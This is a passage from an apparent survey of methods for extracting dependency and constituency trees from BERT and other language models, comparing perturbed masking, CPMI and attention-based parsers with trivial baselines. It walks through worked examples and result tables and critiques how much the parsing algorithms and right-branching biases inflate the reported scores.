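| Linking neighbours, Zhang and Hashimoto | 54.1 | 47.7 |
| CPMI, Hoover and colleagues | 51 | 44 |
| CPMI, Zhang and Hashimoto | 52.4 | 44.8 |
| Conditional mutual information, Zhang and Hashimoto | 58.7 | 50.6 |

The two teams get nearly the same result when they measure the same thing, and in both cases CPMI scores lower than linking neighbouring words. The remaining difference of about six points comes from averaging over possible words.

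Averaging may help partly because it removes negative scores. Mutual information is never negative, so an unlikely combination of words can't break a link. Hoover and colleagues also tried ignoring the sign of CPMI, which has a similar effect. The score for BERT-base rose from 44% to 48% on sentences of all lengths and from 51% to 53% on short ones. They didn't adopt this version because it links words that make each other unlikely, and their hypothesis was about words that tend to occur together.

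Zhang and Hashimoto conclude that a good enough measure of statistical dependence can help a model learn syntax, while Hoover and colleagues are less optimistic about parsing directly from a model's probabilities. The evidence supports a position between the two. Averaging produces trees that beat a trivial baseline in English, but only by a few points, and neither team tested it in the languages where CPMI does worst.

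### Statistical and grammatical dependence

Grammatically linked words tend to be statistically related. In *Syntactic dependencies correspond to word pairs with high mutual information*, Futrell, Qian and colleagues (2019) estimated mutual information between the words' categories, rather than the words themselves, and found that it was higher for linked pairs than for unlinked pairs the same distance apart. But a tendency across many pairs isn't enough to recover the syntax tree of a particular sentence.

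Several results suggest that a low score means CPMI measures something other than grammar, rather than that BERT has learned little grammar. The best attention head in BERT-base picks the right verb for 86.8% of direct objects in *Wall Street Journal* text, while CPMI computed from BERT-large finds only about 37%. The comparison is a little unfair to CPMI, because Clark and colleagues chose the head using annotations and it didn't have to produce a whole tree. Still, BERT clearly has information about direct objects that the CPMI trees miss.

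Hoover and colleagues tested this more directly with a model trained to reconstruct the Penn Treebank's trees as well as to predict words. Its CPMI trees scored 0.45, while the same architecture without the syntactic training and a plain recurrent network both scored 0.44. (These models read from left to right, so their CPMI uses only earlier words.) Explicit syntactic training thus made almost no difference to the score. Better word prediction didn't reliably raise it either. When the team trained BERT-base from scratch, its CPMI trees were most accurate after 100,000 steps, although its predictions kept improving until about a million.

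Word meanings may also obscure the grammar. *Flew* and *kite* are associated partly because people fly kites, whereas the grammatical relation requires only a verb and a noun. Hoover and colleagues therefore calculated CPMI for parts of speech, using a small classifier trained to predict the part of speech at a masked position. The best score was again 0.48, for BERT-base, and XLNet's scores fell. A second classifier, designed to discard irrelevant information, gave scores between 0.36 and 0.41. Using parts of speech instead of particular words therefore doesn't recover the missing grammatical structure, at least with these classifiers.

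Words can be statistically dependent without being grammatically linked, and vice versa. In one of Zhang and Hashimoto's examples, conditional mutual information sensibly links *or* to *either*, but the treebank attaches *or* to one of the words it joins. Chomsky's *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* has clear grammar, although hardly any of its words normally occur together. Ordinary text contains milder cases. Of the 1,287 pairs of content words that human annotators linked in Yuret's test sentences, about 14% had no positive mutual information in 100 million words of news.

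Redundancy can hide links in any impact matrix, and it also lowers the CPMI between grammatically linked words. In *She wants to leave*, BERT might give *to* a probability of 0.98 with *leave* masked and 0.99 with it visible. The CPMI is only 0.015 bits, even though *to* attaches to *leave* in the reference tree.

The mismatch occurs in causal models as well as masked ones. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023) measures how much each earlier word affects a causal model's next prediction. How strongly two words tend to occur together predicted this effect better than whether they were grammatically linked or referred to the same thing.

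## Turning a matrix of word pairs into a tree

The tree extraction algorithm can matter as much as the model. Using the same BERT model and impact matrices, Wu and colleagues got a UAS of 41.7% with one algorithm and 33.2% with another. The trivial baseline of linking each word to the next scores 35.0%, which is between the two.

### Three algorithms on one matrix

The impact matrix below is an invented example for the phrase *either tea or coffee*. The predicted words are again in the rows, and a high score counts as evidence that the column's word governs the row's word.

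| | either | tea | or | coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| tea | 1 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| or | 5 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| coffee | 1 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

In Universal Dependencies, *tea* is the root, *either* and *coffee* attach to *tea*, and *or* attaches to *coffee*. The matrix also has high scores between *either* and *or*, as in Zhang and Hashimoto's example, although the treebank doesn't link them.

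The Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm finds the tree with the highest total score. Given *tea* as the root, it works like this:

1. Attach every other word to its highest-scoring governing word. *Coffee* goes to *tea* (9), *either* to *or* (6), and *or* to *either* (5).
2. Look for loops. *Either* and *or* now govern each other, so neither is connected to the root.
3. Break the loop where it costs least. Moving *or* to *coffee* loses 1 point and moving it to *tea* loses 3. Moving *either* to *tea* loses 4, and to *coffee* 5. So *or* moves to *coffee*.

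In longer sentences the repair can create new loops, so the algorithm treats each loop as a single word and repeats the steps. Here the total is 19. Two of the three links are right, but *either* still attaches to *or*, and that link crosses the one between *tea* and *coffee*.

Eisner's algorithm finds the highest-scoring tree that has no crossing links. It combines short stretches of words into longer ones, keeping the best partial trees for each stretch. It adds a link only between the two ends of a stretch, so links can nest but never cross. For *tea or coffee*, the best partial tree under *tea* links *coffee* to *tea* (9) and *or* to *coffee* (4). *Either* must then attach to *tea* (2), because a link from any later word would pass over the root. The total is only 15, but all the links match the reference.

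The third algorithm builds a constituency tree. Wu and colleagues call it MART, for matrix-based top-down parser. To split the stretch from word i to word j, it tries every cut and keeps the one that maximises

F(A, A) + F(B, B) − F(A, B) − F(B, A)

where A is the words before the cut, B is the words after it, and F(X, Y) is the average score in the rows of X and the columns of Y, leaving out the diagonal. A good cut therefore has high scores within each part and low scores between them. A single word has no scores of its own, which the example counts as 0.

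| Cut | Within left part | Within right part | Between parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either / tea or coffee | 0 | 4.83 | 3.00 + 2.33 | −0.50 |
| either tea / or coffee | 1.50 | 3.50 | 4.50 + 4.25 | −3.75 |
| either tea or / coffee | 3.17 | 0 | 4.33 + 4.33 | −5.50 |

The first cut scores highest, so MART separates *either* from *tea or coffee*. It then splits the remaining phrase in the same way, and cutting after *tea* (−7.5) scores higher than cutting after *or* (−9.5). The result is [either [tea [or coffee]]]. MART doesn't require the root as input, but like most such algorithms, it can only split phrases in two.

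### Syntactic distance

A simpler way to split a sentence uses only the syntactic distance between each pair of neighbouring words, a number that should be large if a major phrase boundary falls between them. The algorithm cuts the sentence at the largest distance, then cuts each part at its own largest distance, until only single words remain. If the three distances in *The kite flew away* are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the first cut comes after *kite*, which gives [[The kite] [flew away]].

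Earlier systems trained a network to produce these distances. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, took them from attention patterns instead. Their assumption is that words in the same phrase spread their attention over the sentence in similar ways. The distance between two neighbours is then the difference between their rows in the attention table:

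dᵢ = f(g(wᵢ), g(wᵢ₊₁))

Here g gives a word's row of attention weights and f compares two rows. One choice for f is the Hellinger distance, which is the Euclidean distance between the square roots of the two rows' weights, divided by √2. For example, the rows (0.64, 0.36) and (0.36, 0.64) are 0.2 apart. The distance ranges from 0 for identical rows to 1 for rows with no overlap.

This uses attention differently from the most-attended-word method. Two words that don't attend to each other can still be close if they both attend to the same third word.

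### Trees from attention weights

The first studies used translation models. In *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato and Tiedemann (2018) trained seven transformers to translate English into other languages. Each model's encoder, which reads the English sentence, has 48 attention heads. They ran Chu-Liu/Edmonds on every head's weights for 1,000 English sentences, supplying the correct root for each.

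The best head's UAS ranged from 31.8% in the Turkish model, which had by far the least training data, to 38.9% in the Chinese one. Random weights gave 10.1%, a right-branching tree 35.1%, and a supervised parser 88.2%. Raganato and Tiedemann noticed that the higher-scoring trees link each word to the next. One head in the Czech model matched the right-branching baseline to two decimal places, at 35.08%, so it presumably does only this, which is enough to beat random weights by 25 points.

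*From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken* (Mareček and Rosa, 2019) also uses translation encoders, for English, German and French, but builds constituency trees. In about two thirds of the heads, there are runs of consecutive words that all attend to the same token. These runs look like the bars of a balustrade on a heatmap, and many cover a phrase. The method treats each run as a candidate phrase and scores it by the average attention to the shared token, summed over all 96 heads. It then rescales the scores so that short phrases don't dominate and searches for the best binary tree.

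| Language | Trees from attention (F1) | Best balanced tree (F1) | Untrained model (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32.6–32.8 | 26.8 | 22.3 |
| German | 42.6–43.6 | 34.8 | 29.3 |
| French | 41.9–44.2 | 31.3 | 25.3 |

Each range covers two target languages. These numbers aren't comparable with the usual bracket F1, because Mareček and Rosa count a phrase as correct if it doesn't cross any phrase in the reference, even if the reference lacks it. The reference trees also came from a parser. But the method beats an untrained model by 10 to 19 points, and it uses every head, so nobody had to pick the good ones. The main gap is that they didn't test right-branching trees as a baseline, although they attribute the low English scores to the strongly right-branching shape of the English reference trees. Their trivial baselines are balanced trees, which split each phrase roughly in half.

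They also tried choosing heads by adding them one at a time to maximise precision on 100 parsed sentences. This raised F1 by 3 to 10 points, but they suspect some overfitting and draw no strong conclusions. On average, about a third of the chosen heads were in the first layer, where most heads attend to a fixed position or cover only short runs of words.

Kim and colleagues moved from translation encoders to eight language models, two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. On the Penn Treebank test set, F1 ranged from 32.4 for BERT-base to 40.1 for XLNet-base, compared with 39.4 for right-branching trees and 18.1 for random ones. Only XLNet-base beat the right-branching baseline, which GPT2-medium tied. On MNLI, where the sentences are shorter and a parser supplied the reference trees, right-branching trees scored over 50 and XLNet-base no more than 39.3.

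The method has no trained parameters, but it does use annotated trees. For each model, Kim and colleagues picked the layer, the head (or the average of a layer's heads) and the distance measure that worked best on a validation set. They also tried hidden states in place of attention. For BERT-base, this makes 348 combinations. They tested on different sentences, so the scores should be fair, but someone studying a language without annotated trees couldn't choose this way.

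In *Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2020) removed this last use of annotation. They rank heads by how cleanly their attention patterns divide a sentence into nested groups. A head ranks higher when the words within a phrase have similar attention patterns and the two halves of each split have different ones. Without the second criterion, a head that gives every word the same pattern would get a perfect score. The ranking also gives longer phrases more weight. The parser then combines the trees from the top-ranked heads.

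| Model | Heads ranked without trees (F1) | All heads (F1) | Top 20 heads chosen with annotated trees (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 37.1 | 35.8 | 42.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 42.1 | 39.6 | 45.0 |
| XLNet-base | 42.7 | 42.4 | 46.4 |
| GPT2 | 27.2 | 26.1 | 38.5 |

The last column comes from an earlier method without the new ranking. Choosing heads with annotated trees adds 3 to 6 points for the first three models and 11 for GPT2. Li and colleagues expected their ranking to do badly on GPT2 because half of a causal model's attention table is empty. In these four models, the ranking improves on using all the heads by at most 2.5 points.

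RoBERTa-base and XLNet-base beat right-branching trees here, and their trees are very different from that baseline. XLNet-base finds 58% of noun phrases and 31% of verb phrases, while right-branching trees find 24% and 71%. This difference is better evidence than the total score that the models have learned more than the tendency of English phrases to branch right, because a method that had learned only that would have the same strengths as the baseline.

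Li and colleagues ranked the heads of multilingual models on unannotated English sentences, then used the same heads to parse eight other languages. With XLM-R, the trees beat the best trivial tree by 11 to 24 points in all eight, compared with 6 points in English. These margins may overstate the improvement, because right-branching trees score exactly 0 in Hebrew and Hungarian and only 1.3 in French, which is hard to explain by grammar. Punctuation is one possible cause. If the final full stop stays in the sentence, every right-branching phrase contains it and almost none can match the reference.

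### What the algorithm contributes

An extraction algorithm can raise the score by adding facts about English that are missing from the model's matrix. Algorithms in this work commonly add three such facts.

Links seldom cross in English, so banning crossings mostly removes wrong answers, as it did for *either* and *or*. Wu and colleagues report 41.7% with Eisner's algorithm, which bans crossing links, and 33.2% with Chu-Liu/Edmonds, which allows them. On *Wall Street Journal* sentences of about ten words or fewer, the scores are 58.6% and 51.5%. On scientific abstracts, where the units are clauses, the ban makes almost no difference (34.2% and 34.4%).

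Supplying the correct root guarantees one correct attachment per sentence. In a 21-word sentence that is worth 4.8 points, about half of the 10% that random trees score on the treebank Raganato and Tiedemann used. It also helps determine the direction of the other links. In one later experiment, Wu and colleagues had to choose the root from the matrix, and took the word with the largest row total. In the example above, this is *coffee*, with 13 against 12 for *tea*. Eisner's algorithm then finds the same three links, but the one between *tea* and *coffee* points the wrong way, so UAS falls from 4 out of 4 to 2 out of 4, while UUAS doesn't change. Wu and colleagues also gave the baselines the correct root, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves all the scores too high.

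**Right-branching trees.** Kim and colleagues measured the effect of this preference by adding it deliberately. They increased each syntactic distance by an amount that shrinks steadily from the start of the sentence to the end:

d̂ᵢ = dᵢ + λ · average(d) · (1 − (i − 1)/(m − 1))

where m is the number of gaps between words and λ, which they set to 1.5, controls the strength. Larger distances near the start make the algorithm cut there first, which splits words off from the left. In *The kite flew away*, the distances 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 become 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the tree changes from [[The kite] [flew away]] to [The [kite [flew away]]]. Here the preference spoils a correct tree, but over the Penn Treebank it helps every model:

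| Source of the trees | F1 without the preference | F1 with it |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 32.4 | 42.3 |
| BERT-large | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 33.8 | 42.1 |
| GPT2-medium | 39.4 | 42.3 |
| XLNet-base | 40.1 | 48.3 |
| Right-branching trees | 39.4 | – |

*Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency* (Li and Lu, 2023) lists the same BERT scores beside a slightly higher right-branching baseline of 39.8. Against either baseline, BERT-base scores about 7 points lower without the preference and about 3 points higher with it. Because the preference accounts for ten of the points in the 42.3, that score alone doesn't show that BERT's attention reflects English phrase structure better than a trivial tree does.

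The gains are mostly in the types of constituent that right-branching trees already recover well. BERT-base's recall rises from 28% to 49% for verb phrases and from 28% to 45% for subordinate clauses, but only from 42% to 46% for noun phrases. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models don't properly capture the right-branching nature of English, at least as their method measures it. Without help, BERT-base still finds 63% of adverb phrases, compared with 38% for right-branching trees, so its attention contains some information about short phrases.

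The preference for right-branching trees can also be an unintended result of an algorithm's design. Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, examined an algorithm that several well-known papers had used to get trees from recurrent networks. It scores each word instead of each gap between words, and splits a phrase just before the highest-scoring word. That word is then the first in the right-hand part and still has the highest score there, so the next cut separates it from the words after it, as in a right-branching tree, whatever the scores are.

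As a result, the algorithm can't produce some trees, such as [[some trees] [[grow branches] leftwards]], where the right-hand part begins with a two-word phrase. It can produce 13 of the 14 binary trees for five words, but only 2,327 of the 4,862 for ten words, and the share tends to zero as sentences get longer. With random scores, a phrase at the end of the sentence is twice as likely to appear in the tree as one of the same length at the start.

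Dyer and colleagues then reversed the bias by placing the cut just after the highest-scoring word. With scores from an ordinary recurrent language model, F1 on the Penn Treebank fell from 47.0 to 33.8. Part of this drop may have occurred because the network's scores mark the start of a phrase better than the end. Dyer and colleagues also showed that, with the original cut, the ordinary network does about as well as one designed to learn hierarchical structure, which had scored 47.7. They suggest scoring whole phrases or the gaps between words, instead of single words. Kim and colleagues score gaps, using syntactic distances between neighbouring words, so their method avoids this bias unless they add it on purpose.

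Wu and colleagues also gave MART a right-branching preference, to match the systems they compared it with, and report that removing it lowers the score by only 0.9 points. The 2020 paper *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models* analyses the language model, the features taken from it and the parsing algorithm as separate sources of bias, and reports branching biases in many recent methods.

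In *StructLens*, Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026) build spanning trees from the hidden states of two causal models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, scoring each pair of tokens by how close their states are. They allow a token to attach only to an earlier one, and prove that the best tree then attaches each token to the most similar token before it, since links that all point backwards can't form a loop. The constraint alone guarantees a tree, and the first token is always the root. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) uses the same trees to compare layers and models. Neither paper needs the trees to match a treebank. Sakajo and colleagues count how often connected pieces of the tree cover consecutive tokens, which happens most in the middle layers. To check that this isn't an effect of position, they shuffled the input and found fewer such pieces.

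### Random scores and untrained models

The simplest control is to run the same algorithm on random scores. This shows how much the algorithm gets right without information from any model, but it can badly underestimate a bias toward one branching direction. In Dyer and colleagues' simulations, the right-branching version scored 19.9 on random input and the left-branching version 16.8, a gap of about 3 points. On scores from a real network, the gap was 13 points. With random scores, both versions split the sentence in the wrong places, so the bias makes little difference. It matters much more when the scores are partly right. The mirrored version of an algorithm, or a version without the bias, is therefore a useful second control.

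An untrained model with random weights is a stricter baseline than random numbers, because its scores still depend on the architecture, word positions and repeated words. With Kim and colleagues' method, attention from an untrained XLNet-base scores 20.1, close to the 18.1 for random trees, and training the model raises the score to 40.1. Kim and colleagues also trained a linear layer on annotated trees to predict the distances from hidden states. This layer raised the untrained XLNet-base to 41.2, slightly more than the trained model scores without it.

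The right-branching baseline, which needs no model and scores 39.4, is still needed with either control. The control also has to use the same settings as the result it checks. Kim and colleagues list only one set of scores for the untrained XLNet, with the other baselines. They give none for an untrained model with the right-branching preference added. If an untrained model's distances are all similar, the preference would decide most of the cuts, and the score could be much closer to 39 than to 20. BERT-base's 42.3 would then be a much smaller improvement over an untrained model than a comparison with 20.1 suggests.

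## How closely the trees from perturbed masking match human grammar

Dependency trees from perturbed masking match human annotation much better than trees from an untrained model, but only a little better than a trivial tree. Wu and colleagues extracted them from BERT-base with Eisner's algorithm and the correct root, using two sets of English sentences. The numbers are UAS in percent:

| Source of the trees | 1,000 sentences, about 21 words on average | *Wall Street Journal*, about ten words or fewer |
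|---|---|---|
| BERT, distance between states (Dist) | 41.7 | 58.6 |
| BERT, change in probability (Prob) | 34.1 | 52.7 |
| Next-word chain | 35.0 | 49.5 |
| Previous-word chain | 10.7 | 20.6 |
| BERT with random weights | 10.2 | 16.9 |

Trained BERT scores 31.5 points higher than untrained BERT, which shows that training put something related to grammar into the matrix. It beats the next-word chain by 6.7 points, or one or two more correct words in a 21-word sentence, and with Prob this lead disappears on the longer sentences. Wu and colleagues conclude that the relations BERT has learned are mostly simple and local. The trees give most words the wrong governing word, so the survey *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) overstates the result when it credits the method with "high accuracy". A supervised parser scored 88.2% in Raganato and Tiedemann's similar test.

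BERT does better when the direction of the links is ignored, with a UUAS of 52.1% against 39.9% for the chain. Its lead is larger on neutral edge direction (NED), at 69.6% against 41.2%. Roy Schwartz and colleagues proposed this measure in 2011 because annotation schemes disagree about which word governs which. Under NED, a word's predicted parent is correct if it is the word's parent, child or grandparent in the reference tree.

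In *It closed on Sunday*, for example, the reference attaches *on* to *Sunday* and *Sunday* to *closed*. BERT's tree instead attaches *Sunday* to *on*, as some older annotation schemes do. If it also attaches *on* to *closed*, both words count as wrong under UAS but right under NED. Wu and colleagues take the higher NED scores as a sign that BERT captures links between words without following one particular scheme. But NED also accepts attachments that are wrong under any scheme, as a later example shows.

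The method did worse on scientific abstracts, where its trees were less accurate than trees that attach each clause to the previous one. Most of the correct links were between neighbouring clauses. When one clause came between the two that should be linked, BERT's trees found 7.3% of the links and those from an untrained BERT found 7.5%.

### Phrases

The phrase trees have an even smaller lead. These are the scores for MART, the algorithm that splits a sentence where the impact between the two parts is low. The last five rows give the share of each phrase type that the trees recover in the standard Penn Treebank test set.

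| | MART with BERT | Right-branching trees |
|---|---|---|
| F1, standard test set | 42.1 | 39.8 |
| F1, about ten words or fewer | 58.0 | 56.7 |
| Noun phrases | 44.6 | 25.0 |
| Prepositional phrases | 50.6 | 42.4 |
| Verb phrases | 47.0 | 71.8 |
| Clauses | 66.1 | 74.2 |
| Subordinate clauses | 51.9 | 68.8 |

Without the right-branching preference that Wu and colleagues built into MART, its lead on the standard test set falls from 2.3 points to 1.4. A right-branching tree, which needs no model, finds 68.8% of subordinate clauses, while MART finds 51.9%. This weakens Wu and colleagues' claim that BERT captures clauses well, which they based on a comparison with ON-LSTM, a network designed to learn phrase structure, whose best version finds 15.4%. The noun phrase results are better evidence for BERT, because MART finds nearly twice as many noun phrases as the right-branching tree.

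Niu, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT’s Syntactic Competence*, compared MART's trees with right-branching ones. On the standard test set, MART's trees had an F1 of 56.1 against right-branching trees and 42.1 against the annotation. On short sentences, the scores were 78.6 and 58.0. The comparison is slightly biased against MART, because its trees split every phrase in two, as right-branching trees do. They could therefore match right-branching trees perfectly, but no binary tree can score above 84.3 against the annotation. Even as a share of that maximum, MART's score against the annotation is only 50%, below the 56.1% for right-branching trees.

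When Niu and colleagues replaced BERT's vectors with random ones, MART scored 29.7 on the standard test set and 51.6 on short sentences. Random trees score about 18 or 19 on the standard set, so the other ten points or so probably come from the algorithm's preference for right-branching trees. With BERT's own vectors, the score is 12 points higher than with random vectors on the standard set, but only 6 points higher on short sentences.

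Niu and colleagues also ran MART with Roark-Hollingshead distances, taken from the correct tree, in place of BERT's vectors. The distance between two neighbouring words depends on the height of the smallest phrase that contains both. In *My dog is cute*, it is 1/4 between *My* and *dog*, which form a noun phrase, 3/4 between *dog* and *is*, where the subject ends, and 2/4 between *is* and *cute*. They prove that these distances completely determine a binary tree, yet MART scored only 50.1 with them. The test is rough because a column of distances isn't an impact matrix, but it suggests that some of MART's errors come from the algorithm rather than from BERT.

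The distances can also be compared with impact directly, without any trees. If words in the same phrase have a strong impact on each other, impact should be low where the distance is high, giving a strong negative correlation. Niu and colleagues found weak positive correlations instead, averaging 0.20 to 0.26 per sentence on the standard test set, depending on the direction of the impact.

One likely reason is that grammatical links often cross the boundaries of large phrases. In *My dog is cute*, the biggest boundary falls between the subject and the verb, which help to predict each other. The test also covers only neighbouring words, whereas MART averages over whole blocks of the matrix. Since MART does better with BERT's vectors than with random ones, the useful information is presumably in the scores for words further apart.

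Niu and colleagues prefer to test BERT by removing its word vectors. They trained a network to write out the annotated tree from several inputs, then left out one input at a time. They report that leaving out the word vectors lowers performance, but their results are mixed. With the distances and parts of speech as inputs, the network got the exact shape of 8.0% of trees. Adding BERT's vectors lowered this to 5.5%, although it raised the share of outputs that were well-formed trees from 16.5% to 18.1%. The distances alone determine the tree, but the network got only 7.7% right when given just those, so it made poor use of its inputs. This experiment is no better than MART at settling how much grammar BERT encodes.

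### Attraction to the root

In Buder-Gröndahl's replication, BERT's trees gave 58% of the 21,047 words a different governing word from the annotation, equivalent to a UAS of 41.7%. In 35% of these errors, BERT's trees linked the word to the root of the sentence.

*Then the commercial ends* is a simple example:

| Word | Governing word in the reference | BERT's tree | Next-word chain |
|---|---|---|---|
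| then | ends | ends ✓ | the |
| the | commercial | ends | commercial ✓ |
| commercial | ends | ends ✓ | ends ✓ |
| ends | (root) | (root) ✓ | (root) ✓ |

BERT's tree attaches every other word to the verb, even the article. It gets three of the four words right, the same as the chain. Under NED it gets all four, because *ends* governs *commercial*, which governs *the*. So a high NED score can come from attaching words to the root as well as from a different but reasonable annotation scheme.

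The longer sentence *I don't know why I chose her* has an embedded clause. *Why* refers to the reason for choosing, so in the reference tree it attaches to *chose*, and *chose* attaches to *know*. In BERT's tree, *why* attaches to *know*, as if it referred to the reason for knowing. No mainstream theory of grammar analyses the sentence that way, but the link would again count as correct under NED.

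These errors are far more common in embedded clauses. BERT's trees get 24% of subjects wrong when the governing word is the root of the sentence, compared with 81% in relative clauses and 92% in clauses that serve as the object of another verb. For direct objects, the figures are 15%, 78% and 73%. Buder-Gröndahl concludes that BERT's trees avoid recursion, the nesting of one structure inside another of the same kind.

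Part of this contrast is automatic, however, because a tree that attached every word to the root would get all the root's dependents right and everything else wrong. The tendency to attach words to the root and the errors in embedded clauses are therefore largely the same finding.

In Buder-Gröndahl's full counts, the root has an average of 5.4 dependents per sentence in the annotation and about 8.0 in BERT's trees. Excluding the root itself, BERT's trees are correct for 69% of the words that the root governs and 28% of all other words.

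The counts also imply a baseline that Wu and colleagues didn't include. With the correct root supplied, attaching every word to it would score about 30%, not far below the next-word chain's 35%, although the two trees have very different shapes. BERT's 41.7% might therefore come largely from a mixture of the two patterns, with some words linked to a neighbour and others to the main verb. The mean distance between a word and its governing word is 3.66 in BERT's trees and 3.52 in the annotation, which Buder-Gröndahl takes as evidence that a preference for local links doesn't explain the errors. But a few long links to the root can offset many short ones in an average, so these figures are consistent with a mixture, though they don't prove it.

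### Whether the supplied root causes the attraction

Wu and colleagues gave the algorithm the correct root and thought this might improve their results slightly. The replication evidently did the same, since the root of BERT's tree differs from the annotation in only 36 of 993 sentences. Fixing the root in advance could contribute to the attraction. Eisner's algorithm doesn't allow crossing links, so no link can pass over the root. If the word that best predicts *why* is on the far side of the root, *why* has to attach to another word, and it can always attach to the root.

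Wu and colleagues also supplied the correct root for an untrained BERT, so its score helps show how much supplying the root affects the trees. The trained BERT's trees attach about 40% of the other words to the root. If the untrained model's trees attached as many, without regard to grammar, about 27% of those links would be right by chance. With the root itself also counted as correct, the UAS would be nearly 15%, before counting any other correct links. The untrained model scores 10.2%, so its trees probably attach far fewer words to the root. Supplying the root may strengthen the trained BERT's tendency to attach words to it, but most of that tendency seems to come from the model's impact matrix.

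A direct check would be to choose the root from the matrix and recount the links to it. Elsewhere, Wu and colleagues choose the root by the largest row total, but they don't report how often this finds the correct one. The largest column total would probably work better for this check, because the main verb seems to stand out by how much it affects the other words.

### A different annotation scheme

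Some of the errors may be disagreements with Universal Dependencies rather than with grammar. An alternative, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), makes function words the governing words. In *browse at the morning market*, Universal Dependencies attaches *at* to *market* and *market* to *browse*, whereas SUD attaches *market* to *at* and *at* to *browse*. BERT's tree also attaches *market* to *at*, so at least one more word would count as correct under SUD.

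Buder-Gröndahl finds that such reversals are common and considers them a genuine syntactic difference, at least when the prepositional phrase modifies the root. In other positions the pattern is less reliable, and the noun often attaches to the root instead.

Reversing the annotation of prepositions and possessive markers would remove at most about a quarter of the disagreements. These words account for 1,799 of the 12,290 wrong attachments, and in another 1,135 cases BERT's tree wrongly makes one of them the governing word. The true gain would be smaller, because the reversal would also make some correct attachments wrong, and because about 200 of the 1,135 cases are articles and other determiners that BERT's tree attaches to a preposition.

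The baselines would also change. Linking each word to its neighbour finds one of the four links in *browse at the morning market* under Universal Dependencies and two under SUD. In Hoover and colleagues' test, where prepositions govern their nouns, this baseline had a UUAS of 49%, about nine points higher than in Wu and colleagues' test. The two tests use different sentences, so the scheme may not explain the whole difference. But BERT's 12-point lead in UUAS could shrink even under a scheme that suits its trees better.

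The remaining errors would still be errors under other schemes. In *there was a time*, BERT's tree attaches both *a* and *time* to *was*. Some linguists treat the article as the governing word of a noun phrase, but then *time* should attach to *a*. In *this will put new limits on*, the tree attaches the adjective *new* to the verb, while all the mainstream frameworks treat adjectives as modifying nouns. They also all keep the subject of an embedded clause inside that clause.

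### A grammar of BERT's own

When reviewers called their results underwhelming, Wu and colleagues replied that a close match with human grammar isn't guaranteed, because the method isn't given any. They think it uncovers the "natural" syntax that BERT acquired from plain text. Buder-Gröndahl accepts this as the method's main goal and defends it against criticism from Niu and colleagues that relies on annotated trees. But after examining the errors, Buder-Gröndahl doubts that human grammar is the right analogy for BERT.

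This defence can accommodate any result, because trees that match the annotation count as evidence of grammar and trees that differ from it count as evidence of a different grammar. Eisner's algorithm also produces trees from an untrained BERT, and nobody would say that those reveal a grammar the model has learned. The claim that BERT has learned a different grammar needs a test that doesn't rely on a treebank and that could show it to be false.

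A real grammar should be systematic, so one test is whether the trees treat the same construction alike. Articles and other determiners suit this test because there are about 2,000 of them and their use is simple. BERT's trees attach 46% of them to the word that the annotation specifies, but don't attach the others consistently to any one alternative. Where the noun follows a preposition, for instance, 261 determiners are attached to the wrong word: 101 to a preposition, 66 to an adjective, 62 to the root and the rest elsewhere. This counts against the defence, though a more complicated rule could still explain the variation.

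The trees should also stay similar when the method changes slightly. Dist and Prob both measure how much one word matters to another in the same model, but their UAS differs by 7.6 points, so at least 7.6% of words must have different heads in the two sets of trees. The actual share could be much larger, and Wu and colleagues don't report it. If it is large, the "natural" syntax would depend on the researcher's choice of measure. It would also be useful to train several copies of BERT from different random starting points and compare their trees.

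The strictest test would use the model's behaviour. If the trees describe a grammar that the model uses, models with more accurate or more consistent trees should presumably be better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) ran this kind of test on three trained probes, comparing how well each recovered trees from a range of models with how well those models did on BLiMP. The relationship was very weak and not statistically significant for any of the probes. When types of grammatical rule were considered separately, two of the probes showed a significant correlation, but only for agreement between words like *herself* and the words they refer to. A similar result for perturbed masking would be strong evidence that its trees don't show the grammar BERT uses.

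### The lower-bound argument

Wu and colleagues also describe their scores as a lower bound on BERT's ability to parse without supervision. A better method might extract more, so a low score doesn't prove that BERT lacks the information. This argument is sound, but it is in some tension with the claim about BERT's own grammar, because the lower bound assumes that human annotation is the right target and that claim implies it isn't.

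Evidence from attention supports the argument. Htut and colleagues tested single attention heads of BERT-large on English sentences from the same parallel treebank. The second column below comes from the share of errors that Buder-Gröndahl reports for each relation, and the others from Htut and colleagues' test. All numbers are percentages of correct links:

| Relation | Trees from perturbed masking | Best attention head | Best fixed distance |
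|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 46 | 96.3 | 56.7 |
| Preposition and its noun | 27 | 88.8 | 38.7 |
| Object | 50 | 86.4 | 40.5 |
| Adjective modifying a noun | 46 | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| Adverb | 50 | 62.6 | 57.6 |
| Subject | 53 | 60.7 | 40.4 |

The comparison favours the attention heads because they belong to a larger model, a link counts in either direction, and Htut and colleagues used the annotation to choose the best head for each relation. The last column also uses the best distance for each relation, while a tree has to handle all relations at once. But the 50-point gap for determiners is too large for the scoring alone to explain. BERT has information about which noun an article belongs to, and perturbed masking misses much of it.

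One reason may be that *the* is often easy to predict without its noun, so the verb may have the greater impact. The trees do beat the best fixed distance for subjects and objects, where the verb is usually the governing word. This is consistent with the measure picking out informative words.

The score is a useful lower bound only if it comes from the model, though, and much of it comes from the extraction algorithm and English word order. The experiment therefore shows only that BERT's matrix contains some grammatical information that the next-word rule lacks.

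### Whether the trees are useful

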